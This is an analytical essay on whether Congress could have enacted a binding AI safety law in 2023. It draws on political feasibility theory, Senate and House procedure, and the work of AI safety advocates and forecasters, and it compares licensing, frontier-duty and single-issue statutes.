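# Could Congress Have Passed a Binding AI Law in 2023?

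## What the question means and how Congress stood in 2023

In November 2022 the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that brought artificial intelligence (AI) to wide public attention. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports 88 AI bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. In its surveys of elected officials in counties, cities and townships, the share who wanted government to regulate AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% a year later, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. Yet the 118th Congress, which sat from January 2023 to January 2025, passed no law that bound the developers of the most capable AI systems. In June 2025 there was still no federal law giving broad authority to regulate the development or use of AI, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing from the Congressional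 Research Service, Congress's own research staff.

Commentators disagree about whether that was a failure, and whose. Chakravorti (2024), in *How Washington Missed the Boat on AI Regulation*, argues that Congress missed an opportunity. *How Congress dropped the ball on AI safety* (Center for AI Policy, 2025) also blames legislators, for two years of deliberation that ended without action. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, focuses instead on the AI safety advocates, the organisations that press governments to guard against severe harm from advanced AI. He thinks the opportunity after ChatGPT was too small for what they attempted, and asks whether they could have acted differently. Others reply that no strategy would have produced a federal statute.

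The public events behind the dispute fell within about seven months of 2023:

- **22 March.** The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. According to Neuron Makers' *The Year of Governance*, an online timeline, about 33,000 people eventually signed and no pause followed.
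- **16 May.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified in the Senate and asked for federal licensing of the most advanced models.
- **30 May.** The Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman signed it, as did the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.
- **21 July.** Seven companies, OpenAI and Google among them, made voluntary commitments to the White House on the testing and security of their systems.
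- **30 October.** President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, a directive to federal agencies that needs no vote in Congress.

### Three sizes of statute

A binding statute is a law passed by Congress that puts enforceable duties on private parties. The July commitments do not qualify, because the companies could abandon them without breaking a law. The October order does not qualify either, because it came from the president alone. A law that only funds research or commissions a study is a statute, but not a binding one, because it puts no duties on private developers.

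Binding statutes vary widely in how much they require, and much of the disagreement about 2023 comes from people having different kinds in mind. The most demanding one compared here is a licensing statute, which would require developers to get a federal agency's permission to train or release certain models. A company planning a very large training run would have to apply and wait for a decision before starting. Altman asked the Senate for this kind of law.

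A frontier-duties statute is smaller. It applies to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which legislators often define by the amount of computation used to train them. Developers need no licence, but they must test their models, report incidents or submit to audits. These duties can be modest even though they are binding. California, for example, requires companies to report an AI catastrophe within fifteen days, and The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) includes the complaint that no government body can do anything once the report arrives.

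The smallest kind of binding AI law is a single-issue statute, which sets an enforceable rule on one use or harm of AI. An example would be a ban on deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of a real person) in campaign advertisements. Hatz and colleagues count three states that passed laws on AI and deepfakes in political advertising in 2023.

In October 2023, the law firm Covington's *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) said it was likely that at least some targeted AI legislation could soon become law. *2023's most pleasant surprise* (Lazzaro, 2023) reported that by December, after a series of Senate forums on AI, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer was describing comprehensive bipartisan legislation as "exceedingly ambitious". The two judgements are compatible, but Covington's forecast is weaker evidence for a binding law than it seems, because its targeted bills included measures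 to help federal agencies use AI, which would not bind companies.

### What "achievable" means

To call a statute achievable may mean that it was possible at all, or that it was likely to pass if capable people tried. The philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, a 2012 article that helped to start the current debate on the subject, offered a test for each meaning. Their binary test asks only whether a hard constraint, such as logic or the laws of nature, rules the outcome out. Their scalar test deals in degrees: one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable, given that the agent in question tries and given the soft constraints that make success harder without excluding it. Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, lists economic, institutional and cultural facts as the obvious soft constraints, and writes the two tests as formulas:

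BF(O) if and only if there is an action A such that P(O | A) > 0

SF(O) = P(O | max A)

Here O is the outcome, A is an action open to some agent, and P(O | A) is the probability of the outcome given the action. In the first line, any probability above zero makes the outcome feasible. In the second line, feasibility equals the probability of the outcome under the best available action ("max A").

On the binary test, Congress could have passed a binding AI law in 2023, because nothing in logic or nature stopped a majority of the House, 60 senators and the president from agreeing on a licensing statute. By the same test, they could also have banned computers. Lawford-Smith calls the binary view "all but useless in politics" for this reason, and she keeps it only to rule out the truly impossible.

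Defining feasibility as likelihood has the opposite problem, because it rules out too much. *The feasibility issue*, by Southwood, points out that Australia is virtually certain not to invade the tiny island state of Tuvalu, though it could. If "achievable" meant only "likely to happen", every law that legislators did not care to pass would count as beyond their reach, and no one could criticise them for inaction. Southwood's survey therefore gives more credit to conditional accounts, which he and Geoffrey Brennan first proposed in 2007. On these accounts, an outcome is feasible for people who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. By that standard, the Australian government can process refugees on its own soil, though it is set against doing so, but cannot eradicate recreational drug use however hard it tries. The dispute over 2023 is about whether Congress would have been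 reasonably likely to pass an AI statute if it had tried.

One difficulty with the conditional account is deciding how likely "reasonably likely" must be. In *The reasonability threshold in feasibility as 'conditional probability'*, Chahboun describes a jump from a fifth floor with a one-in-ten chance of survival. The jump is reasonable if the building is on fire but foolish if the aim is to catch the last bus. Chahboun still defends a fixed threshold, but the example shows how easily people arguing about AI can confuse an attempt's chance of success with whether it is worth making. Someone who thinks advanced AI may kill everyone will consider a 5% chance of a statute well worth a year's work, but the high stakes don't raise that chance. Lawford-Smith separates the two judgements, and anyone assessing 2023 can do the same by first estimating the probability and then asking whether the attempt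 was worth making.

In Lawford-Smith's account, an outcome is feasible only within a stated period. Congressional rules set that period here, because a bill must become law within the two-year Congress in which it is introduced. A bill introduced in the summer of 2023 therefore had until 3 January 2025. She also distinguishes what people can do now from what they could become able to do. She cannot speak Portuguese, for example, but she can enrol in a class. Similarly, advocates who had a finished bill when ChatGPT appeared would have had options in 2023 that others could gain only after using part of the period to draft one.

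An AI statute of a given size was achievable if a particular group of capable people, making the best attempt open to them, would have had a fair chance of getting it into law before the 118th Congress ended. We still need to specify which people.

The answer depends on whose ability is in question, because Lawford-Smith counts other people's unwillingness against feasibility but never the agent's own. Otherwise, anyone could escape a duty by being unwilling to fulfil it. Other people's unwillingness is part of the circumstances in which the agent has to work. For the advocates, who had no votes, those circumstances included the reluctance of every legislator, so a statute was achievable only if better arguments, drafts or alliances could have overcome it. For Schumer and his colleagues in the Senate leadership, their own priorities don't count as a constraint, but those of the House leadership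 and Republican senators do. The president could propose a law, bargain for it and sign it, but only a member of Congress can introduce a bill.

Treating Congress as the agent does not help much, because if all 535 members count as trying, the probability of success is close to one and the question is already answered. Southwood notes that many political groups are not unified enough to count as agents, and that even where each member could do their part, whether they could do it together remains open. A critic who says that Congress could have acted and a defender who says that advocates could not have made it act may both be right.

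The conditional account excuses nobody for a lack of will, which is also open to doubt. Southwood imagines that the Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps has such a strong phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the sea where someone is drowning. On the conditional account, the rescue is feasible because he would succeed if he tried, even though there is no prospect of his trying. Party leaders may sometimes face a milder form of this problem. A Speaker of the House who would lose the post by bringing a bill to a vote could pass it but will not try. Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, makes the related complaint that the conditional account leaves the hard questions to the meaning of "trying". For Congress, the best remedy is to look at the particular people whose consent a bill needs.

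### The path of a bill and who can stop it

Erman, in *What is Political About Political Feasibility?*, proposes that an outcome is politically feasible when a political pathway leads to it from present conditions. For a federal statute, House and Senate rules set most of that pathway, and the November 2022 elections had settled the membership of both chambers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 118th Congress* (2024), the House opened in January 2023 with 222 Republicans, 212 Democrats and one vacant seat. The Senate had 49 Republicans, 48 Democrats and three Independents who sided with the Democrats, giving them a 51 to 49 majority. By December 2024 the House had 220 Republicans, 211 Democrats and four vacant seats, and the Senate balance was unchanged. Biden, a Democrat, was president throughout, so neither party could legislate without the other.

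The first blocking point (a stage or a person able to stop a bill) is the committee. After a member introduces a bill, it goes to the committee that handles its subject. In the House, several committees may each receive a part, which is likely for a bill that creates a regulator, sets penalties and touches on national security. The chair decides which bills get a hearing, where witnesses testify, and which get a markup, where members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can handle, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and a chair can stop a bill by not acting on it. Chairs come from the majority, so an AI bill in 2023 normally needed a willing Republican chair in the House and a willing chair from the Democratic caucus in the Senate.

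The majority leadership can block a bill in the House because it largely decides what comes to a vote on the floor. Leaders can choose between two main procedures. Suspension of the rules limits debate to 40 minutes and allows no amendments from the floor, but passage takes two-thirds of those voting. That is 290 in a full House, so even if every Democrat had voted for an AI bill, it would have needed almost 80 Republicans. A special rule from the Rules Committee, where the majority holds nine of the thirteen seats, allows passage by a simple majority. With the House's January 2023 membership, Republican leaders using a special rule could lose only four of their own members if every Democrat opposed them. Six Republicans joining all the Democrats would also have made a majority, but they could not easily have brought a bill to the floor against the leadership's wishes.

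A bare majority of the Senate ordinarily cannot end debate, so senators who oppose a bill can filibuster it, preventing a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. To limit debate, the Senate can vote for cloture. At least 16 senators must sign a cloture motion, which comes to a vote two days of session later and usually needs 60 votes to pass. This means 41 senators can block most bills. In 2023, a bill supported by the whole Democratic side still needed nine Republican votes to reach 60.

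Cloture also takes time, and the Senate may have to go through it once to take up a bill and again to finish it. Hamlin calls the resulting problem co-feasibility, meaning that several actions may each be feasible alone but not all feasible together. The Senate could have found a week for an AI bill in 2023, but it would have been harder to do so without giving up something the majority leader wanted more.

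If both chambers pass a bill, they must still agree on identical wording. They can send amendments back and forth, or appoint a conference committee with members from both chambers to write a compromise, on which each chamber then votes. Either chamber can stop the bill at this stage by refusing the other's text. Once they agree, the bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber, which Congress rarely achieves. Of the people who could have stopped an AI safety bill in 2023, President Biden was probably the least likely to do so if it reached him.

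The Senate can save days of floor time by taking up and passing a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but any one of the hundred senators can block this by objecting. The objection need not be public. If a senator warns the majority leader of an objection in advance, the leader usually does not make the request. This is known as a "hold" on the bill.

The other shortcut is to attach a measure to a must-pass bill, one that Congress expects to enact on schedule. The usual choice is the annual defence authorization, which sets military policy and which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. Senate rules make this easier because amendments there generally need not concern the subject of the bill. An attached measure can become law without a separate vote, but it still has to satisfy the committee leaders who negotiate the final text, and they tend to drop whatever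 endangers the larger bill. Both shortcuts favour small measures. A page of text on deepfakes may provoke no objection, whereas a new agency with power over which models a company may train would give senators and several committee chairs something to object to.

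## The case that a federal statute was within reach

People who believe Congress could have passed an AI statute in 2023 argue that lawmakers were curious and undecided, that AI companies had asked for rules, that too few advocates were in Washington to use the opportunity, and that Congress sometimes passes large laws quickly. They rarely claim that Congress came close to passing one.

Much of the public case comes from three people. Akash Wasil met congressional staff in the spring of 2023 and described the meetings in Orpheus and hath's dialogue *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, where he appears as Orpheus. Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied for a statute until it closed in 2025. Samuel Hammond, an economist, bet money on his forecast in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023).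 Wasil and CAIP proposed licensing, but Hammond could have won his bet with a much smaller law.

### Receptive offices

In March 2023 Wasil began working on policy at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement in May. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration had asked for public comments on AI accountability, and he was helping to write the Center's response. He wanted to know how people in Congress would react to the Center's ideas, so he went to Washington and emailed the staff who handled technology policy.

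He had about 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers in May and June. Most had few fixed opinions about AI and wanted someone to explain the basics, such as what a large language model is, though he had half expected them to dismiss extinction as science fiction. Some introduced him to colleagues or sent him work that their offices were drafting, and a few introduced him to a total of two members of Congress. He came away thinking that Congress would consider an extremely wide range of ideas, and that AI safety advocates could and should have made more of the opportunity.

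The best evidence in Wasil's account is that many staffers in these meetings asked whether he had draft legislation, often for the licensing regime he was describing in his comments to the agency. They asked in the same weeks that Altman asked the Senate for licensing. Wasil had no draft to give them, only a paper of more than twenty pages and, from about halfway through his visit, a one-page summary. He says he would bring a bill if he did it again, because people take a visitor with legislative text more seriously.

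His own figures make the interest look shallower. About 10% of the offices told him their member was very interested and was considering introducing a bill or taking a central part in someone else's. That is five to seven offices if every meeting was with a different one. Even this sample probably leans towards the interested, because it consists of people who answered an email about AI. He counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help move a bill. Many others took the danger seriously but had no plans to work on it, and were glad somebody else was. Most of the people he met were legislative assistants or legislative correspondents, who rank below an office's chief of staff and legislative director.

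One reader, who had tried similar work in Washington in 2018, objected that Wasil had described Congress without using the words "committee" or "chair". The reader thought that a fifth of the members hold more than four-fifths of the power, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to meet because their staff spend the day making visitors feel heard. The reader also thought the requests for a draft were ordinary, because staff like visitors to bring a finished solution that they can rewrite or throw away.

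Wasil agreed that committees are extremely important. He said a bill's supporters should ideally have a chair who thinks well of it and at least one committee member who will champion it. He did not claim to have found either, and nothing in his account shows that he had. He also said that few bills pass, for "rather boring reasons", and that the usual result is nothing, especially when different parties control the two chambers. His meetings are good evidence that a licensing bill would have found readers in the spring of 2023, but much weaker evidence that it would have had a hearing.

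### The companies' invitation

Companies usually resist new regulations that would cover them, but in May 2023 the head of the best-known AI company asked for one. In September a larger group of executives gave Schumer a more general endorsement at the first of his closed-door forums on AI. Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Bill Gates took part. Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and he told reporters afterwards that every person had raised a hand, according to Axios. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said AI legislation could get done in the next year.

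A month before the forum, Hammond conceded that it is always hard to pass laws affecting a rich and powerful industry, but he saw the AI companies' requests for regulation as a point in favour of a law. He also thought people overestimated the chip industry's political power. Car dealerships and restaurant franchises arguably had more influence in Congress than Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, because they employ more people and have premises in every congressional district.

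Raising a hand did not commit an executive to any particular law. Schumer's question specified no rule, agency or penalty, so an executive could answer yes and then oppose every bill that followed. The same answer was consistent with support for a licensing agency, a ban on deepfakes, or a weak federal standard that would mainly serve to displace state laws on the same subject (preemption). It was even consistent with the view in Zuckerberg's prepared remarks that it was better for American companies to set the standard, working with the government. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that senators had to sit and listen without questioning the executives, so nobody in that session could press them on what they would accept. The ninth and last forum took place on 6 December, and Fortune (2023) reported that Schumer was still promising to share next steps soon.

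Altman's request in May is better evidence than the show of hands, because he proposed a licence and said which models it should cover. But he was only one executive, and his request did not commit his competitors. Smaller companies and sceptical legislators also had a reason to distrust the idea, since a company that already leads the field can bear the cost of a licence more easily than a newcomer can. Green-Lowe, who wanted mandatory rules, expected executives to resist any regulation that had a real effect on safety, because it would mean sharing power with officials they did not know or trust.

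The companies' statements mattered only if they changed what some legislator was willing to do. They may have made it respectable for a cautious member to support regulation in general. Good evidence that they helped a particular bill would be a company endorsing its text and continuing to endorse it after the committee began to amend it.

### Too few people asking

In a fundraising post in spring 2025, Green-Lowe wrote that an opportunity had "arguably" arisen two years earlier, when Congress panicked over warnings from Yoshua Bengio, Altman and others. He said "the opportunity was wasted" because the AI safety movement had no concrete policy to offer and no network of advocates to support one.

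He thinks Congress is the right institution to persuade because it can override very large companies and seldom repeals its own laws, whereas a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened to Biden's. He also thinks that a good policy idea, unlike a good technical idea, does not spread unaided. Engineers will adopt a technique that makes their systems more reliable, but a law that restrains a company has opponents, and most legislators never hear of it. He puts the value of the movement's work on AI policy as a product:

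expected value = Q × P

If the field's advocacy has almost no power, further research to improve its ideas achieves almost nothing. One writer estimates that the field had three researchers for every advocate, a ratio he considers backwards.

He uses an imaginary staffer's year to show why he gives P so much weight. A staffer who works 3,000 hours and covers six areas of policy has 500 hours for technology. Split among twenty topics, that leaves 25 hours for AI, and with 25 AI proposals in circulation, each gets one hour a year. Interruptions cut the hour to about 20 or 30 minutes, and an idea that nobody explains in person will probably not get even that. The numbers are invented, but they fit what Wasil saw. Wasil thought that merely moving AI up a staffer's list of a hundred priorities was useful.

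Wasil's preparations for the trip also support the claim that few people were asking. He consulted 10 to 20 people who worked on AI governance, and the vast majority had never spoken to congressional staff. One prominent figure told him not to go. Wasil accepted that clumsy newcomers could do damage, but he thought the prevailing attitude to new efforts was too dismissive and had slowed them considerably.

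The Center for AI Policy launched in June 2023. Its founders wanted to pass a law in what they called "this policy window", a limited period in which public attention, a ready proposal and favourable political conditions coincide. The group proposed a federal authority that would license advanced AI systems and monitor the hardware used to build them. Developers would have been strictly liable for extreme harms, meaning that victims would not have to prove negligence, and the authority could have shut down frontier development in a clear emergency.

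The organisation was very small for that aim. Its first team was four volunteers with no political experience. Its initial money came from the Lightspeed Grants programme and private donors, and it soon told potential supporters that a lack of funds was limiting its hiring. Green-Lowe and his colleague Jakub Kraus had met more than 50 congressional staffers while they were still drafting a model bill, according to *Talking With People Who Speak to Congressional Staffers about AI risk*. Much of the original team left soon after CAIP made its first professional hires in the winter of 2023.

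CAIP published the bill in April 2024, eleven months after Altman's testimony. This left less than nine months for committee work, two floor votes and an agreement between the chambers. CAIP averaged about six full-time-equivalent staff and reached its full complement of ten in January 2025, the month the 118th Congress ended. By then, CAIP was asking the next Congress to move beyond studies and recommendations in *The Cost of Congressional Inaction on AI Legislation*.

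By the spring of 2025 it had held 406 meetings with congressional offices. Three offices had accepted its edits to their draft bills, and in one case the edits gave a safety office more power. Green-Lowe says these offices belonged to relatively senior members, but he does not identify them because naming them would breach Washington norms. None of the bills passed, which he attributes to a historically unproductive Congress.

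CAIP closed later that year because it could not raise enough money. A former member of its policy staff afterwards said it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. The staff had also disagreed about its direction, and two of the founding team had left early. Donors therefore had reasons to doubt CAIP whatever they thought about advocacy. The former staff member also believed that donors set a higher bar for advocacy than for research, and made a rough guess that direct advocacy received about $20 million of some $800 million spent on AI safety each year. The stated range was 1% to 15% of the total. By comparison, Meta alone spent $24 million on lobbying in 2024, according to Green-Lowe.

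All this makes a good case that advocates were few, late and short of money. But they wasted an opportunity only if a prompt, well-funded campaign would probably have produced a law, and Green-Lowe's own post gives reasons to doubt that. He warns that Congress may take no action on a subject for months or years "no matter how skillfully advocates present their case". He also discusses two milder measures, more money for the federal institute that writes voluntary AI standards and a publicly funded pool of computing power for academic researchers. Neither had passed, though both had broad support and imposed no duties on developers. He blames wars, leadership struggles, the budget and the presidential election, and says advocates could do little about the timing. If those distractions could hold up popular spending bills, a licensing bill with powerful opponents would have had a harder time.

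Wasil and Green-Lowe also differ on how open Congress was. Wasil found almost no settled opinions in the spring of 2023. Two years later, Green-Lowe wrote that any legally binding duty on American developers was at the edge of what Congress would discuss, and that proposing a ban or pause on superintelligence research drew blank stares and quickly ended the meeting. Perhaps the openness faded, in which case the first months were unusually valuable and the lack of a draft was a serious omission. Or the openness may never have reached far beyond junior staff, who will listen politely to a new subject before their bosses are asked to vote on it. The two accounts do not show which explanation is right, and the charge of a wasted opportunity depends heavily on the first.

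### Laws that come in bursts

In an article published on 11 August 2023, Hammond addresses the most common reason for pessimism, that Congress usually does nothing. He accepts that inaction is the right first guess. The sceptic in his article also points out that Congress had yet to finish the defence authorization and the renewal of aviation law, and that 2024 would be an election year. Hammond thinks all three points depend on the near future resembling the recent past.

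A base rate, the frequency of a type of event, is a poor guide when the events come in bursts. If Congress ignores a subject for nine years and transforms the law in the tenth, the average is one-tenth of a transformation a year, which describes none of those years. Hammond argues that this problem applies to forecasts about Congress. "No change" may be the best single guess, but the distribution of outcomes has more than one peak, and large changes are more likely than a run of quiet years would suggest.

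Hammond's precedent is the CARES Act, the $2.2 trillion Covid-19 relief law of March 2020. By his account, Congress drafted and passed it just two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. In January, nobody would have predicted that Congress was about to abandon its schedule. It also had a defence authorization bill to write that year and an election in November. Congress dealt with the emergency first, and later added measures on pandemic supply chains to the defence bill. Hammond concludes that a full calendar is weak evidence against a new law passing, because congressional leaders can clear it when they want to.

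He adds that predictions about Congress can affect the result, because if everyone expects a bill to fail, nobody works on it and it fails. Green-Lowe, describing the lobbyist's side, says that most offices want to support a bill only if it has a good chance of passing, so one of their most common questions is what other groups think of it. Widespread pessimism about AI legislation in 2023 could therefore have been partly self-confirming. But although confidence may win over a hesitant office, it does not give a committee chair who dislikes the bill a reason to schedule it.

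Hammond's comparison with the CARES Act is weaker than he suggests. That law mainly distributed money, during an emergency that members could see in their own districts. A binding AI statute would have imposed duties on companies, and in 2023 its supporters were mostly warning of harms that had not yet happened. Hammond recognized this second difference, comparing awareness of AI with awareness of Covid in January 2020 or, at the latest, early March. He expected some shock within 12 to 18 months to get Congress's attention, though he could not say what it would be.

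Hammond argues that Congress could legislate much faster than its record suggests if alarm about AI suddenly became widespread. This gives only limited support to Green-Lowe's claim about the spring of 2023, which requires the alarm of those months to have been enough already. Hammond thought that most people still had not understood what was happening in August.

He did identify two political pressures that might have produced a law without a catastrophe. Democrats expected to lose the Senate in the 2024 elections, so they had a reason to legislate while they still held it. Fear of deepfakes and automated calls before the vote might also have helped a bundle of other AI measures pass. But if Republicans expected to control the Senate in 2025, they had a reason to wait and write the law themselves, and they controlled the House in the meantime.

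Hammond also pointed to the annual defence authorization as a bill to which AI legislation could readily be attached. The one enacted on 1 January 2021 contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, and the Senate's version of July 2023 mentioned artificial intelligence 131 times. His examples from the 2023 text are a Defense Department competition in deepfake detection and a chief AI officer for the State Department. Neither puts an enforceable duty on a private company. They show that AI provisions can be attached to a must-pass bill, which supports the case for a small measure, but negotiators have little reason to fight over a competition or an official's title.

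### The bet with Ezra Brodey

Hammond bet publicly on his forecast. Ezra Brodey would pay him $400 if Congress passed and the president signed a bill containing "Major AI Regulation" by 10 January 2025. Otherwise, Hammond would pay Brodey $800. The deadline was a week after the 118th Congress ended, to allow for bills that passed in the December rush and reached the president late.

If p is the probability of such a law, Hammond breaks even when his expected gain equals his expected loss:

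400p = 800(1 − p), so p = 800/1,200 = 2/3

At a probability of one-half, Hammond would lose $200 on average. Someone who cared only about the money would take his side only if they thought the chance of a law was above two-thirds. Yet Hammond begins his article by saying that the probability "may not be high in absolute terms", which is an odd way to describe a chance that high. He may have valued a public commitment more than the money, or he may have thought the terms were easy to meet. Brodey did not need to be very pessimistic to accept the bet. Even if he had put the chance of a law at 60%, he would have expected to win $80 on average.

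The terms were certainly broad. Hammond said that the law need not be good or comprehensive, and that it would be enough to affect any one of several areas of AI policy. A question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will the U.S. Congress pass, by January 10, 2025, a major bill*, has the same deadline and lists twenty criteria under seven headings, the first and last of which match those that Hammond quotes. Any one of the twenty was sufficient. They include:

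- a right to have personal data deleted from AI systems
- a duty on AI systems that imitate humans to reveal that they are AI
- third-party audits for bias
- a targeted ban on a high-risk use, such as voice cloning
- disclosure of the computing resources used to train a model
- guidelines or standards for testing AI where human safety is at risk

A single-issue statute on voice cloning would have won the bet, and so would a law requiring developers to disclose their training computation, a modest frontier duty. Non-binding guidelines might have satisfied the last item on the list. A licensing statute would surely have counted, but none of the criteria required one. Even a confident forecast on these terms is weak evidence about the prospects of the law that Altman, Wasil and CAIP had proposed.

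There appears to be no public record of how Hammond and Brodey settled. The absence of a law binding frontier developers suggests that Brodey won, but does not prove it, because the criteria covered many other things and some were vague enough to dispute.

### Who would have had to yield

The case that a statute was within reach requires evidence that a particular person or group with the power to block it would have let it through. Most of the evidence concerns other people. Wasil met junior staff, the executives had no votes in Congress, and CAIP's size is evidence of how hard advocates pushed but not of how much opposition they faced.

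Cantwell's remark comes closest to showing that a statute was within reach, since she chaired a Senate committee with a large part in technology policy and thought a law could be ready within a year. She did not say what it would contain. The best evidence from the House is second-hand. Axios reported that Schumer told reporters in September he had spoken to Kevin McCarthy, the Republican Speaker, and that McCarthy was "encouraging" about bipartisan work on AI. That was not a promise to bring any bill to the floor, and McCarthy lost the speakership within three weeks. Schumer also said that more than 60 senators attended the morning session of his forum. Sixty votes would end a filibuster, but attendance did not show that a senator would vote to create a regulator.

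To be persuasive, the argument would have to name a Republican House committee chair who would have held a markup if Wasil had brought a bill in May 2023, or the nine Republican senators who would have joined the Democrats to end debate. Such people may have existed, but Green-Lowe keeps confidential which three offices took his edits, and Wasil does not identify his four allies, so outsiders cannot check how close either man came to someone with the power to decide.

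The case is easier to make for a short ban on voice cloning, because the same chairs and senators might only have had to avoid blocking it.

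## The case that Congress would not have acted, and the case that trying was premature

People who deny that 2023 was a wasted opportunity have two reasons. Some think nothing the advocates or their allies could have done that year would have produced a federal statute. Leicht thinks the early push for binding rules was unwise because it made a later law harder to pass. A person can hold either view without the other, since a hopeless attempt may do no harm and an attempt with a fair chance may still be badly timed.

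### How few bills become law

The simplest reason to think Congress would not have acted is that nearly all bills fail. *Is the current Congress the least productive of our lifetime?* (Crowley and Jacobson, 2024) reported that the 118th Congress had enacted 42 of the 11,877 bills introduced by 26 March 2024, or about 0.4%. No Congress since at least 1989 had enacted so few by the same point in its term, and the next lowest had enacted 86. At that rate, the 181 AI bills before Congress in 2023 would have produced less than one law.

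The passage rate for all bills is a poor guide to the chances of a serious attempt to make law, because most bills are not serious attempts. Members introduce many bills without expecting them to pass, perhaps to show voters where they stand or to put wording on record that a committee might use later. *Bills and Resolutions in Congress*, a page on the legislation-tracking website GovTrack, notes that bills scheduled for floor action typically have enough support to pass. Most failures therefore come earlier, when a committee chair or party leader does not advance a bill.

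The number of laws is a poor measure too, because one law can contain dozens of former bills. In the National Archives' *118th Congress*, the official list of laws from 2024, a 794-page defence authorization that made up about a quarter of all the pages enacted that session counts the same as a two-page law making the bald eagle the national bird. An AI rule inside the defence bill would have become law while the AI bill it came from was still listed as a failure. Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024) reports that by late October 2024 the 118th Congress had enacted about half as many laws as its predecessor had at the same point (106 against 214), but 58% as many pages.

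A count made in March also misses the many laws enacted at the end of a Congress, which explains why published totals for the 118th Congress disagree. Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades*, published in late December 2024, put the total at just under 150, using data from the public affairs firm Quorum. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *Congress Passing Legislation At Historically Low Clip* repeats GovTrack's total of 274. According to the Archives list, President Biden signed the 150th law on 12 December and another 124 after it, 65 of them in January. Quorum's figure fits a count that stopped around 12 December, and 274 is the right number for the whole Congress.

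With the correct count of 274 laws, the 118th Congress looks less unusual. Axios called it by far the least productive since at least the 1980s, but by GovTrack's count the Congress of 2011 and 2012 enacted 284 laws, only ten more. The late rush was also less impressive than the count suggests, since almost 40 of the last 124 laws named post offices.

Rogers (2025) gives a third total, 636 bills passed out of 19,316 introduced. The 636 must include measures that never became law, because the Archives list has only 274. If 19,316 is the right denominator, about 1.4% became law, four times the rate in March 2024. That rate is still very low, and it still counts bills that nobody tried to pass, which are poor evidence about a bill that people did try to pass.

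### Subjects that Congress was under pressure to address

A better comparison would leave out bills with no serious backing and ask how often Congress acts on prominent subjects. Binder (2014), in *Polarized We Govern?*, measured this for every Congress from 1947 to 2012. She used unsigned editorials in the *New York Times* to identify the issues before each Congress, and counted an issue as salient if the paper had written about it at least four times in those two years. She then checked whether Congress and the president had taken legislative action on it:

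deadlock = salient issues left without action / all salient issues

Across the whole period, Congress failed to act on about 43% of the issues with the most editorials. In 2011 and 2012, it failed to act on 71%. The Congress of those two years is a close political match for the 118th because the parties divided control in the same way. If AI was a salient issue in 2023, the chance that Congress would take some action on it would be about 29% by Binder's measure.

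However, "something" includes limited measures. Binder counted a highway law as a success although it lasted only two years and did not address long-term funding. By the same standard, a law that funded AI research might count, so the chance of a binding AI statute was lower than 29%.

In an essay for the Niskanen Center, the political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee describe tracking 265 goals that majority parties in Congress had set for themselves between 1985 and 2018. Parties got nothing at all on 49% of their goals when control of the government was divided, and on 43% when one party had full control. These odds are much better than Binder's figure for 2011 and 2012, but they apply to goals that a majority party had chosen. Schumer had chosen AI, but Kovacevich (2024), who ran a technology industry group called the Chamber of Progress, expected in *2024 Policy Outlook* that House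 Republicans would spend the year trying to embarrass technology companies and the Biden administration.

The chance that a divided Congress would do something about AI was therefore probably closer to one in four than to one in 300. The chance that it would place new duties on developers was smaller, but neither Binder's data nor Curry and Lee's can show how much smaller.

### What the sceptics predicted

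Some observers forecast failure while the 118th Congress was still sitting. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (Sharma 2024) cites a forecast by Adam Thierer, an analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, titled *My 2024 Tech Policy Prediction is Same as Always: No Legislative Action*. The forecast was correct about duties on AI developers. But Congress rarely acts, so a forecaster who predicts inaction every year will usually be right without knowing anything about AI.

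Thierer's prediction about technology in general proved wrong within months, when Congress passed a law in April 2024 banning the social media app TikTok unless its Chinese parent company, ByteDance, sold it. House Republicans had added the ban to a $95 billion package of military and humanitarian aid, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Congress limps toward the end of a disappointing session*. Congress could therefore impose an enforceable rule on a technology company that year, at least when the rule was attached to an urgent bill and aimed at a Chinese firm.

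Thierer's more detailed argument appeared that spring in the R Street Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Legislative Outlook* (2024). He expected the most ambitious AI bills to have the least chance of passing. He thought opposition to a licensing system or a new agency could delay or destroy any agreement, whereas a bill about how federal agencies use AI might win wide support. He quoted Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat: "If we try to overreach, we may come up with goose eggs." Thierer also thought licensing was bad policy, so his forecast matched his preference, but Warner had no such reason to predict failure.

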